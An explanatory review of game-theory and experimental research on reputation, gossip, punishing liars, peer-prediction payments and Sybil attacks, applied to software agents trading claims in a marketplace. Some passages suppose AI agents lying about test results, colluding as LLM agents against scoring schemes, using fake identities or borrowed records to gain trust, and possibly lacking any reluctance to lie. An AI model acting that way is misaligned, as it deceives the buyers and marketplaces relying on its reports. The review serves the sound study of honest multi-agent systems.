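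Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that under Stern Judging, the errors accumulate until half the population considers any given agent good and the other half considers it bad. This happens even to agents that never help, so reputations no longer carry any information. The errors affect Simple Standing less because it approves of anything a donor does to a bad recipient. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore still agree that a donor that helps is good.

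Murase and Hilbe prove more generally that if opinions are statistically independent, no rule that supports cooperation is evolutionarily stable (able to resist every rare alternative strategy). When Ann's agent decides whether to help Ben's, its best choice depends on how an observer such as Cleo's agent will react. If opinions are independent, Ann's agent can't use its own opinion of Ben's agent to predict Cleo's agent's opinion. It therefore does just as well by ignoring reputations and either helping everyone or helping no one, depending on the payoffs.

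Simple Standing can be unstable even when observers mostly agree. If everyone sees every action and 2% of judgements are wrong, a second observer will agree that an agent is good about 98% of the time. But as long as errors are rare, an agent that looks bad to one observer looks good to about half of the others. A donor that helps this agent anyway keeps its own good reputation with that half, which is worth b/2. Refusing is then the better choice only if b is less than about 2c. In the test-results example b is 4c, so agents gain by helping even those they consider bad, and they stop punishing free riders. A larger benefit from cooperation therefore makes the rule less stable here. Murase and Hilbe add that a mixed population can sometimes survive. In earlier work, agents using Simple Standing coexisted with unconditional helpers and held off free riders.

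### Ways to limit disagreement

One remedy is to count helping a bad partner as good. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that this is necessary when agents assess each other privately, because otherwise cooperators lose their good reputations whenever opinions differ. Only half of the "leading eight" social norms meet this requirement.

Another is to replace the two labels with a score. In Schmid and colleagues' simulations, each good action adds a point and each bad one subtracts a point, on a scale such as −5 to 5, and observers treat anyone at zero or above as good. An agent with a score of 4 has to receive five bad marks in a row before an observer refuses it, so a single misreading does little damage. With this scoring, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions. But the scoring also protects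 cheats, because an agent with a score of 5 can refuse five good partners in full view and still count as good.

Agents can also bring their opinions closer together through gossip, which Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) modelled as a period between observations in which agents repeatedly copy one another's opinions. In Murase and Hilbe's restatement, gossip of duration t leaves a fraction e^(−t) of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce. If 2% of judgements are wrong and b is 4c, their formula makes Stern Judging stable once t exceeds 0.14, when gossip has removed about 13% of the disagreement. A little gossip is therefore enough for stability, but their equations imply that donors would help only 57% of the time at that threshold, compared with 94% at t = 1. In a network of 100 agents, reaching t = 1 requires each agent to replace each of its opinions about 50 times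 between observations, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the network.

A shared registry would need far fewer messages. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that models with public labels in effect assume a central authority that assigns labels everyone adopts. Such an authority removes disagreement, but its labels can still be wrong. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta observe that when a whole population relies on one witness, everyone shares that witness's mistakes.

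### From helping to telling the truth

We can apply these models to lying by reading "helped" as "told the truth". Then c is what the sender gives up by not lying, and b is how much more a true answer is worth to the receiver than a false one. An agent tells the truth so that others will later tell it the truth.

Taken literally, though, the substitution makes lying the punishment. Donors refuse bad partners, so honest agents would lie to liars, and under Simple Standing they would keep their good names. Under Stern Judging, an agent that told a liar the truth would lose its good name. A community could follow such a rule and still be full of false statements. To avoid this, agents need to be able to stay silent or refuse to trade, and observers have to distinguish these responses from lying. Silence or refusal may also be a milder penalty than a lie, since an agent that gets no answer at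 least knows that it lacks the information, whereas a false answer can lead it into a harmful mistake.

The donation game also assumes that every player is sometimes the donor and sometimes the recipient. A supplier's agent mostly makes claims and may have little need for true answers from strangers. For that agent, the benefit b has to be the orders it would lose if it were known to lie, and buyers will withhold those orders only if they lose little by doing so. Standing is still useful here, because a buyer that boycotts a liar shouldn't look unreliable to other suppliers.

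The basic calculation still holds if others can recognise lies. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta let agents secretly skip helping and found that an "honest" population, in which nobody does this, resists cheats only if the chance of discovery times b exceeds c. The same condition can apply to truthfulness if discovery means learning that a statement was a lie. It has the same form as the earlier condition for a supplier and a regular buyer, with b as the future benefit an agent risks losing.

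Their results also suggest that dishonesty is easier to prevent than to reverse. Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating is c/(b(1 − s)), where s is how often agents already cheat. If b is 4c, the needed chance is 25% when no one cheats and 50% when agents cheat half the time. If they cheat more than three quarters of the time, even certain discovery isn't enough, because a good reputation no longer brings much help.

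Assuming that others can recognise a lie is much stronger than assuming that they can recognise a refusal, because honest errors can look like lies. Under Murase and Hilbe's condition for good partners, such errors can make lying the better choice. Suppose that others recognise 30% of lies, which is above the 25% threshold, but that 10% of truthful answers later look like lies because a gauge was wrong. A truthful sender then keeps its good reputation 90% of the time and a liar keeps it 70% of the time. This difference of 20 percentage points is worth 0.8 to the sender, less than the 1 it gives up by telling the truth, so it does better by lying. Without the honest errors, the difference would be 30 points, worth 1.2, and the sender would do better by telling the truth.

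Observers are also likely to disagree more about claims than about donations. Observers of a donation see one of two actions, while observers of a claim may differ about what the sender meant, what it knew and whether an omission counts as lying. The 2% and 10% error rates in these models are therefore optimistic for lying, at least where claims concern judgements more than measurements.

Finally, the reports have to be reliable. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information. Most of the models above assume that it does, and in Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium the recipient is indifferent between a true report and a false one. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) reports that when earlier simulations let players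 fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others, players tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable.

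## Theory: who bears the cost of punishing

In the donation game, an agent that refuses to help a bad partner saves the cost of the donation, but exposing a liar usually costs something. For example, a manufacturer that doubts a supplier's test results has to pay for an independent test and write up the evidence, and it may have to give up a profitable contract.

Suppose 20 manufacturers buy from this supplier. Exposing and punishing it would cost one of them 3 and save the group 30, or 1.5 each. The group would be 27 better off, but the manufacturer that acted would lose 1.5 overall, while the other 19 would each gain 1.5 at no cost. If each considers only its own payoff, none of them acts and the supplier goes on lying, a problem called second-order free riding.

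Models of this problem, such as the donation game, are about cooperation, not truthfulness, so anyone applying them to lying has to add the cost of proving a statement false.

Punishing in a group can reduce the cost. Scientific American describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which agents punish only when enough of them take part. The cost to each is k/nᵃ, where k is the cost of punishing alone, n is the number of punishers and a is greater than 1. The total cost falls as more agents join because an outnumbered target is unlikely to hit back. If k is 3 and a is 2, the cost to each of five manufacturers would be only 0.12. But they would still have to find one another, and a sixth could gain its 1.5 without taking part.

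### Punishing those who fail to punish

The manufacturers could also penalise those that did nothing. If the penalty were more than 1.5, each would do better to act. But imposing the penalty is costly too, so each would again prefer to leave it to someone else. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) calls this an infinite regress. It adds that when everyone behaves well, agents that would punish look the same as agents that wouldn't. The number of non-punishers can then grow by chance until wrongdoing is profitable again.

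Occasional free riding speeds up the decline. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, show that whenever a few free riders appear, punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs but not those of other cooperators. The share of punishers falls a little each time, and eventually the free riders take over.

A large buyer might have enough at stake to punish the supplier alone. If it stood to save 4, it would gain 1 by punishing, but the smaller buyers could then rely on it to do so. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite an earlier result that punishment can spread at first when it benefits the punisher, but only to a modest frequency.

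That result comes from Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), which also gives a way to end the regress. Agents follow a single rule that requires them to punish anyone who breaks the norm, anyone who fails to punish a breach, and anyone who fails to punish that failure. Once nearly everyone follows the rule, it is little burden because there are few breaches to punish. Some human societies have norms of this kind. Mathew (2017) reports that norms among the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya, help to solve the second-order problem.

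The title includes the words "or anything else" because the rule works whether or not the norm benefits anyone. An online discussion, *Is there a definitive intro to punishing non-punishers*, quotes a thought experiment about a country where all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. Suppliers could maintain a norm against disclosing failed tests in the same way, by boycotting any supplier that disclosed a failed test and any other supplier that still dealt with the discloser.

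### Refusing help

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) proposes a penalty that costs the punisher nothing. Agents in the model first choose whether to contribute to a joint project, then go through many rounds of mutual aid in which one member at a time needs help from the rest. Agents called Shunners contribute to the project and later refuse to help anyone who didn't. Each refusal saves them the cost of helping, and they keep their good standing because the group considers the refusal justified.

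In one example, a group of 100 has about 20 rounds of mutual aid. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 5 and access to the aid raises it by about 18, so free riders end up worse off. Shunners earn more than agents that contribute but help everyone, because Shunners don't help members in bad standing. Occasional lapses therefore favour Shunners, whereas they gradually weaken punishers who give up some of their own payoff to punish.

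The mechanism can enforce a useless project as easily as a good one, since the calculation doesn't depend on what the project is worth to the group. It also requires all members to know one another's records, and Panchanathan and Boyd did not analyse what happens when they disagree. Finally, Shunners fail when they are rare. If the other members practise mutual aid but don't care about the project, a Shunner will refuse to help neighbours whom everyone else considers good, and will lose its own standing.

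Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out agents that contribute to the project but give no mutual aid, and that cooperation breaks down when they are added. Under the model's reputation rule, however, these agents would lose their good standing, so the objection seems to depend on how reputations work.

Refusing to help may be free, but agents need records to know whom to refuse, and keeping records is costly. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, show that however small this cost is, agents that use the records without paying for them earn more than agents that pay. The agents that pay die out, and then no one keeps the records. The remedy is to collect a fee in advance and refuse to help any agent that hasn't paid, however well it behaves.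 If help costs the giver 1, is worth 4 to the recipient and fails by accident 1% of the time, the arrangement is stable for any fee below about 2.9 per round. This assumes that everyone knows who has paid.

### Earning a good name by punishing

Punishing can also leave the punisher better off overall by improving its reputation. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) extends the donation game so that a donor can help, refuse or punish. In its numerical example, helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 2, while punishing costs the donor 0.5 and takes 2 from the recipient. Some assessment rules label a donor good if it punishes a bad partner and bad if it merely refuses to help. A good label is then worth 4, because the next donor will give the agent 2 instead of taking 2 away. If observers judge accurately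 enough, this benefit outweighs the cost of punishing, and agents that leave punishment to others are punished themselves.

This solves the second-order problem, but the group usually pays for it, because observers sometimes label a good agent bad. Suppose they assign the wrong label 10% of the time. If agents refuse those they consider bad, the average payoff is 0.9 per encounter. If they punish them instead, it is 0.65, because each mistake now destroys another 2.5. Ohtsuki and colleagues' example gives these results when converted into error rates:

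| How often observers assign the wrong label | Stable policy with the highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| Less than 25% | Help good partners, refuse bad ones |
| 25% to 28.6% | Help good partners, punish bad ones |
| More than 28.6% | Help no one |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 2.5 removes the middle row. Punishment is useful in that row because its harsher penalty keeps agents cooperating when labels are too unreliable for refusal to do so. Claims are harder to judge than donations, so error rates for lying could well be this high, but punishment is the better policy only within a very small range of error rates. Ohtsuki and colleagues add that a group can stay stuck with punishment for a long time even when refusal would serve it better.

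*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) is more favourable to punishment. In its model, some agents help those with a good reputation, punish those with a bad one, and pass on help after receiving it, while others never help. The two types settle into a stable mixture. If punishment is efficient enough and help is valuable enough, punishment raises average welfare by reducing the number of agents that never help. With b at 4 and c at 1, a third of the population would never help if there were no punishment. However, Sasaki and Uchida assume that observers make no mistakes, which removes the main drawback of punishment in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model.

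### Paying someone to punish

If the 20 manufacturers each paid 0.15 into a fund, it could cover the 3 it costs to punish the supplier, and each would still be 1.35 better off. A manufacturer that didn't pay would be 1.5 better off, but a fund makes such free riders easier to identify. Manufacturers pay before any wrongdoing, so the list of payers shows who hasn't paid even when there is nobody to punish. Yamagishi tested such a fund in 1986, in what Sigmund and colleagues describe as the first experiment on public goods with punishment.

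In Sigmund and colleagues' own model, agents copy whichever strategies earn the most. If the punishment fund punishes only agents that contribute nothing to the joint project, its supporters make up one seventh of the population in the long run. If it also punishes agents that contribute to the project but not to the fund, its supporters take over. Agents must also be free to stay out of the project, because free riders prevail when participation is compulsory. When free riding is common, agents earn more by staying out, and as the free riders leave, cooperation can start again.

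In the simulations, a project in which everyone contributes earns each agent 2, and the fund takes 0.7 of that 2 even if nobody needs punishing. Agents that punish individually lose nothing when everyone behaves. The model also doesn't specify who controls the fund.

Rewarding reports is cheaper because the group pays only when someone exposes a lie. If no other manufacturer would act, a reward of just over 1.5 is enough to make exposing the supplier worthwhile. If another is likely to act anyway, the reward has to exceed 3, because a manufacturer could gain 1.5 just by waiting. *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, a study of people, suggests that rewarding punishers may work better than punishing those who don't punish.

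Rewarding all honest agents would cost far more than penalising dishonest ones. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* finds that institutions can secure full cooperation much more cheaply with penalties than with rewards. Once everyone complies, an institution has no one to penalise, but it would still have to pay everyone's rewards. Rewarding agents for reporting lies also requires funding, and it gives them a reason to make false accusations.

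### Shutting a liar out

Exclusion can benefit those who impose it when they share a common pool. Suppose five agents share a project that triples whatever they put in, and four of them contribute 1 each. The project returns 12, or 2.4 per agent, so each contributor gains 1.4 after subtracting its contribution. If the contributors exclude the fifth agent, each receives 3 and gains 2. In Sasaki and Uchida's 2013 model, an agent therefore benefits from excluding a free rider if doing so costs less than the increase in its own share, here 0.6. Excluders can spread even when they are initially rare among free riders, which ordinary punishers cannot do. But if excluders must pay to monitor the others, cooperators that don't monitor earn more than they do, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

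Panchanathan and Boyd's free penalty is available only when dealing with the other agent is itself a cost. In trade, a buyer that shuns a supplier gives up a useful partner. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* makes the general point that cooperators who withdraw from free riders also lose the benefits of cooperation. Suppose the dishonest supplier's parts earn each buyer 5 a month and the next best supplier's parts earn 4. A boycott then costs each buyer 1 a month, and a buyer that can check the parts itself may see no reason to join.

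The harm to the supplier depends on how many buyers know about the lie and act on it. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis model the harm from ostracism as rising with the number who take part. If a lie earns the supplier 10 and its future business is worth 18, spread equally over 20 buyers, at least 12 of them must learn of the lie and stop buying to make it unprofitable.

One buyer that keeps ordering its usual amount would therefore make little difference. But the supplier now has a reason to offer that buyer a discount, which would give it an advantage over the buyers observing the boycott and may tempt them to return. The buyer could also order more than it needs and resell the parts under its own name. The supplier could then keep most of its sales even though 19 of its 20 customers had left.

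The other buyers could shun the one that keeps dealing with the supplier. That buyer would keep its good reputation under Simple Standing but lose it under Stern Judging. Stern Judging would therefore deter buyers from breaking the boycott, but it remains weak under private assessment. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, found that with private assessment Stern Judging could sustain cooperation only if agents had few neighbours and help was valuable enough.

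### When the punishers are software

None of these models represents software, so their implications for AI agents are inferences rather than findings. Most obviously, checking records and sending reports may take much less effort. If exposing the supplier cost 1 instead of 3, a manufacturer's agent would gain 0.5 by acting alone, but it would gain more if another agent acted instead. If the 20 agents decide independently and all act with the same probability, then in equilibrium the supplier escapes about 65% of the time. At a cost of 0.1, it would escape about 6% of the time. A shared protocol could further reduce agents' waiting for one another by assigning each case to one agent at random.

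Small checking costs can add up because agents have to check true claims as well as false ones. If a check uses 0.01 worth of computation and time, and one claim in a thousand is false, agents spend an average of 10 to find each lie. Software also does little to reduce the cost of a physical test, such as running a part until it breaks. Each agent's share of the benefit also shrinks as the market grows. If 2,000 buyers split the saving of 30, each gains 0.015, so sending a report may not be worth even a small expense.

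Retaliation may also become easier. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* gives retaliation as one reason punishing others is costly. A supplier's agent could answer an accusation with dozens of complaints about the accuser, at almost no expense, and the accuser's owner would have to deal with them.

Owners could program their agents to punish liars despite these costs, which would solve the problem if every owner did so. But each owner would save money by removing the instruction from its own agent. Other companies cannot inspect that agent's configuration, so they would notice only if it failed to punish a liar when its turn came. A marketplace could more easily enforce an entry fee that pays for checking, because its software can refuse any agent that hasn't paid.

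## Theory: false accusations, collusion and fake identities

### Honest mistakes

A group that punishes liars based on reports will also punish some honest agents, even if no reporter lies, because reporters make mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents in a market are liars. Reporters examine every agent and flag 90% of the liars and 5% of the honest agents. They flag 45 liars and about 47 honest agents, so 51% of the agents they flag are innocent. The share is this high despite the low error rate because honest agents outnumber liars nineteen to one.

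The market could wait to act against an agent until two reporters have flagged it. If the reporters' mistakes are unrelated, both will flag 81% of the liars but only 0.25% of the honest agents. The share of agents flagged by both who are honest then falls to about 6%. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on gossip, cites evidence that people also give more credit to gossip from several independent sources.

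Two copies of one language model may not be independent in this sense. If both misread an unusual test log in the same way, the second report adds no information, and the innocent share stays at 51% however many copies the market consults. Even if the second reporter repeats the first one's verdict only one time in five and otherwise judges independently, the innocent share is still 22%. Reporters built on different models should help, but they would still make the same mistake if they all relied on one faulty gauge.

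### Deliberate lies

Other false reports are intentional. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* analyses how a reporter's choice between honesty and dishonesty depends on its stake in the listener and in the agent it describes. For example, a supplier that falsely accuses a rival gains when the rival loses orders, and it loses nothing if the buyer that believed the accusation ends up with worse parts.

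*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) adds lying about other agents to Ohtsuki and colleagues' model of helping and punishing. Each of 100 agents could pass on its opinions honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or reverse every opinion. At the start, 80% reported honestly and 80% helped only good partners, and successful strategies then spread. Across four assessment rules, cooperation lasted 10,000 generations in 187 of 6,800 simulations, none of them under Stern Judging. Starting with 90% instead of 80% raised the total only to 214.

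Cooperation collapsed because lying reporters did no worse than honest ones, as in Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium, so the number of liars drifted at random. Honest agents added to the damage by repeating lies they believed. By the formula that Számadó and colleagues use, when the recipient of help gains four times what the helper loses, reputations become too unreliable to support cooperation once the chance of a wrong label exceeds 37.5%.

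An earlier model gave a more hopeful result. Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, simulated 39 strategies in a game where most pairs met only once. Cooperators that started rumours about defectors survived against defectors that claimed to be cooperative, except when true rumours were scarce and false ones spread quickly. Under those conditions, cooperators survived if they passed on only rumours heard from agents that had cooperated with them, but not if they relied only on their own experience.

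But the liars in that model lied only about themselves, and all of them were defectors. Számadó and colleagues point out that avoiding defectors therefore also removes the liars. A supplier that delivers good parts but slanders its competitors would not be excluded this way. Both models measured cooperation, and neither rewarded accurate reports for their own sake.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether listeners should ignore agents they distrust. In *A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism*, Seki and Nakamaru (2016) found that believing all gossip usually worked better than disbelieving untrustworthy speakers. They also found that when some agents lied, a moderate amount of gossip supported altruism better than a lot of it. In *The evolution of cooperation when players privately evaluate others' reputations*, Fukuda and Nakamaru found that once liars were present,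 the successful cooperators put their own experience first, ignored unreliable sources and used only the latest gossip.

Ignoring a speaker means losing its true reports as well as its false ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) found that cooperation was more fragile when agents exchanged gossip only with those they thought well of, because defectors also had useful information, but none of the agents lied on purpose. Putting one's own experience first also does little to help a buyer that has never dealt with the supplier before.

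Listeners can also misjudge credibility. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes simulations in which agents talk only about how honest each of them is. The agents doubted messages that conflicted with what they already believed, and in many runs they judged the most honest agent to be fairly dishonest. A habitual liar could gain a good reputation by flattering others, especially other liars, who then praised it in their own lies.

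### Rating the reporters

Számadó and colleagues argue that checking reports and punishing the false ones creates a further problem, because the checkers could lie too and somebody would have to check them. To solve this, Odouard and Price (2022) propose in *Tit for Tattling* that an agent's reports count towards its own reputation.

In this model, each agent carries a single label, good or bad. After two agents interact, each labels the other according to Stern Judging. With probability p, an observer compares an agent's report with the one it would have made itself. It labels the agent good if the reports match, and bad if they differ or the agent stays silent. Another agent may be watching the observer, also with probability p, so every observer risks its own reputation.

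Odouard and Price's equations show how strong the incentive is. Suppose help costs 1 and is worth 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and errors reverse the expected response to an agent's conduct 5% of the time:

| Chance that an observer checks a report | Expected loss from a false report | Net loss from refusing a good partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.86 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.05 |

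In the first row, a rival could get an agent to make a false accusation by paying it anything above 0.32. More checking raises that price but weakens the incentive to help, because the verdict on an agent's report overwrites the verdict on its conduct. Separate scores for conduct and reporting might avoid this problem.

The system depends on occasional mistakes. If nobody ever refused a good partner, an agent willing to call every refusal good would look the same as an honest reporter, and such agents could multiply unnoticed. The proof also assumes that nearly everyone already follows the rule and that observers can see what happened. Observers could see whether an agent sent test results, but usually not whether a carbon figure was true. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* found that even among people, the opportunity to cross-check reduced dishonest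 gossip about rivals only when competition was weak.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A marketplace that can't check reports against the truth can compare them with each other, but simply paying for agreement can reward false reports. Suppose half of all suppliers are careful, and 85% of their parts are sound, compared with 45% of other suppliers' parts. A buyer that receives a faulty part will suspect a careless supplier, but the next buyer from that supplier still has a 54% chance of receiving a sound part. If the marketplace pays the first buyer for matching the next buyer's report, the first buyer does best to report "sound" even though its part was faulty.

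These probabilities come from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, who propose a method called peer prediction:

1. The marketplace turns the first buyer's report into a forecast of the second buyer's report. After "sound", it forecasts a 71% chance that the second buyer will also say "sound". After "faulty", it forecasts 54%.
2. The second buyer reports.
3. The marketplace scores the first buyer by the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the second buyer reported.

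The buyer with the faulty part believes the right forecast is 54%. Telling the truth produces that forecast, whereas a false report would produce an overoptimistic 71%. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches the buyer's belief, so the buyer expects to score −0.69 by telling the truth and −0.75 by lying. The marketplace can add a constant to make the payments positive and scale them up to cover the effort of reporting. Honesty is then an equilibrium, since each buyer does best by telling the truth if the other does.

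A payment scheme that makes honest reporting an equilibrium can also have lying equilibria that pay more. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of two clients rating a plumber, who has a 75% chance of doing good work for either. Each client earns $1.54 if both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. When the other client is honest, a client earns $1 more on average by telling the truth than by lying, whichever kind of work they received. Honest clients earn $1.40 on average. But they would earn $1.54 each if both always reported good work, and $2.62 each if both always reported bad work, whatever the plumber did. Neither would gain by breaking such an agreement alone. According to Jurca and Faltings, whenever a scheme of this kind allows two possible reports and compares each client's report with only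 one other, at least one lying equilibrium pays more than honesty.

Their remedy treats unanimous reports as suspicious, because even good plumbers sometimes fail. The marketplace compares each report with at least four others and pays the most when it matches all but one of them. In the plumber example, it could pay $5 to a client whose report matches exactly three of the other four, while five clients who all send the same report would earn nothing. If the other clients are honest, a client who received bad work expects $1.26 for saying so and $0.51 for denying it. A client who received good work expects $1.40 for telling the truth and $0.09 for lying.

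Colluders who coordinate different reports could still beat this simple version. If four agreed to report good work and one to report bad, the four would earn $5 each and could share the money with the fifth. Jurca and Faltings compute payments for several kinds of collusion, depending on how many agents collude, whether they can coordinate different reports and whether they can pay each other. No payment scheme works if one party controls all the reporters.

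Unlike most models of gossip, peer prediction addresses truthful reporting. It assumes that a supplier's quality is the same for every buyer, so one buyer's experience helps predict the next one's. This assumption fails if a supplier lies only to its smallest customers, and a customer that truthfully reports the lie may lose money for disagreeing with the rest. Reporters that share a model's blind spots would also be paid for making the same mistakes. However, Jurca and Faltings expected software agents to respond to such payments more predictably than people, since owners would program their agents to maximise earnings.

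### One owner, many names

Collusion is easier when all the colluders have the same owner. Separate companies have to find one another, divide the gains and worry about betrayal, but a supplier that runs a thousand agents does not. Most of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested coped with two colluding LLM agents, but a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many identities, can involve far more.

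Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman (2005) that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. A symmetric function calculates scores only from the pattern of who rated whom, without treating any particular agent as special. Functions in the style of PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by their links, are symmetric.

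Suppose a marketplace calculates scores from the ratings among 1,000 agents. A badly rated supplier creates 1,000 fake agents and makes them rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The ratings now form two identical networks, and nothing in the pattern shows which is real. A symmetric function scores agents only by that pattern, so it must give the best fake agent the same score as the best real one. The supplier then controls an agent tied for the highest score.

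Cheng and Friedman showed that functions based on flows of trust can resist the attack, because each buyer measures trust from its own position. Suppose Ann's agent has traded enough with Ben's to trust it with up to 10, and Ben's agent trusts the supplier with up to 3. Ann's agent then trusts the supplier with at most 3. The supplier's fakes can declare unlimited trust in one another, but no more than 3 can reach any of them through Ben's agent. But a thousand fakes could each be trusted with 3, so Ann's agent should also limit its total dealings through that link.

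Under this protection, an honest newcomer that nobody vouches for gets a score of zero. Different buyers will also have different scores for the same supplier, which brings back the disagreements that undermine Stern Judging under private assessment. A marketplace could instead accept ratings only with a record of payment. This would make each fake rating more expensive but wouldn't stop a supplier from buying its own parts.

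An attacker may not need false ratings. Xia and Wang studied systems that estimate an agent's ability at one task partly from its record on related tasks. In their test, an agent with a perfect record on a cheap task and no record on the target task took over the target task's assignments. The average shortfall in ability, compared with choosing the best agent for each task, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ignoring related records when an agent had no direct experience of the target task limited the damage, though an attacker could pay to get around this rule. The study measured competence, not honesty, but a supplier could similarly use a record of truthful delivery dates to make its carbon figures credible.

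### The price of a new name

An exposed liar can also start again under a new name. In the earlier supplier example, a lie earns 10, a trusted deal earns 2 a round and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose buyers discover every lie. If new names are free and buyers trust newcomers at once, exposure costs the supplier nothing. To deter the lie, buyers have to make newcomers wait eight rounds for their first profitable order, so that starting again costs 10.3 in today's value, slightly more than the lie earns.

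Buyers can't tell a returning liar from an honest newcomer, so both have to wait eight rounds, which are worth 57% of all the newcomer's future trade. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled cooperation among players who can easily replace their names, and showed that these players can't avoid most of the loss caused by distrust of newcomers.

Waiting also fails if the supplier can register spare names in advance and let them age. An entry fee of about 11.1 per name would prevent this, but honest newcomers would also have to pay it. A refundable deposit would be cheaper for them, though they might lose it because of a false accusation. Friedman and Resnick also suggested a name that each party can obtain only once. A marketplace could approximate this by tying agents to registered companies, provided that forming another company costs more than the supplier earns from a lie.

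### How much evidence to require

However a marketplace collects its reports, it has to decide how many are enough to exclude an agent. With the error rates from the opening example and fully independent reporters, the choices are:

| Reports needed for exclusion | Liars excluded, of 50 | Honest agents excluded, of 950 | Extra chance of exclusion from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 49.5 | 92.6 | 89 points |
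| One reporter only | 45.0 | 47.5 | 85 points |
| Both of two | 40.5 | 2.4 | 81 points |
| All of three | 36.5 | 0.1 | 73 points |

The last column shows the deterrent, since an agent that expects to be excluded whether or not it lies has little reason to be honest. Requiring two reports instead of one wrongly excludes 45 fewer honest agents but misses 4.5 more liars, which is worthwhile unless a missed liar does more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion. Requiring a third report wrongly excludes only about two fewer honest agents and misses another four liars, so it makes sense only if a wrongful exclusion does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a missed liar.

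Giardini and Vilone found that wrongly admitting defectors damaged cooperation more than wrongly excluding cooperators, and they suggest resolving doubts against the accused. That advice suits a group that can easily replace an excluded member and whose errors are random. But when suppliers gain from a rival's exclusion and the marketplace acts on a single report, any supplier can easily get a rival punished by making a false one. If the marketplace always waits for a second report, a supplier can avoid punishment by telling each lie to only one buyer. Other buyers could instead respond to a single report by testing the accused supplier's next deliveries, which does little harm to an innocent supplier and may produce the second piece of evidence.

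## Experiments with people: lying under threat of punishment or a bad name

The models in the preceding sections mostly assume that agents lie whenever they benefit and punish only when they gain by it. But many people will sometimes tell the truth when a lie would benefit them, and punish others when they gain nothing by it. Economists have measured truthfulness, rather than cooperation, in laboratory games where the experimenter knows which messages are false.

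### A game with one informed player

Many of the games are based on one that Gneezy published in 2005. A sender knows how much each of two options would pay both players. He tells a receiver, who doesn't know the payoffs, which option is better for her, and she then chooses one. The option that is worse for her pays him more, so he gains if she believes a lie.

Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018), in *Punishing liars*, added a third option that paid both players poorly and ran the game with students in Spain. The sender earned €5 if the receiver accepted an honest recommendation. When a successful lie would earn the sender €1 more and cost the receiver €1, 31% of 72 senders were honest. The share was 38% when the same lie would cost the receiver €10, and 14% when it would earn the sender €10 more.

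Even these figures may overstate honesty. Sutter (2007) points out in *Deception through telling the truth?!* that a sender who expects the receiver to disbelieve him can mislead her with a true message. This is easiest with two options, because a receiver who rejects one must take the other.

Many people, however, avoid lying even when nobody can catch them. In another common test, participants privately roll a die, or do something similar, and earn more by claiming a better result. Across 72 such studies with more than 32,000 participants, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Senders in Behnk and colleagues' game were much less reluctant to lie, so this reluctance varies with the situation. A threat of punishment only has to add to this reluctance where it exists, but an LLM agent may have none.

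### Punishing the lie as well as the loss

A receiver may punish a liar for the lie itself or only for the lost money. Brandts and Charness (2003), in *Truth or Consequences*, separated these motives in a game about promises, with 212 participants at Berkeley. The sender announced which of two moves he would make. The generous move normally paid him 6 and the receiver 9, while the selfish one paid him 12 and her 3. After a selfish move, she could reduce both payoffs to 2, which cost her 1 and him 10. Each unit was worth $1.50, and no pair met twice.

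Among receivers who had to decide in advance how they would respond, 28% chose to punish a selfish move if the sender had promised the generous one, compared with 12% if he had announced the selfish one. Among receivers who decided after seeing his move, the rates were 56% and 27%. The payoffs were the same whether or not he had lied, so the broken promise itself more than doubled the rate of punishment. Each comparison involves few cases, but both show the same pattern.

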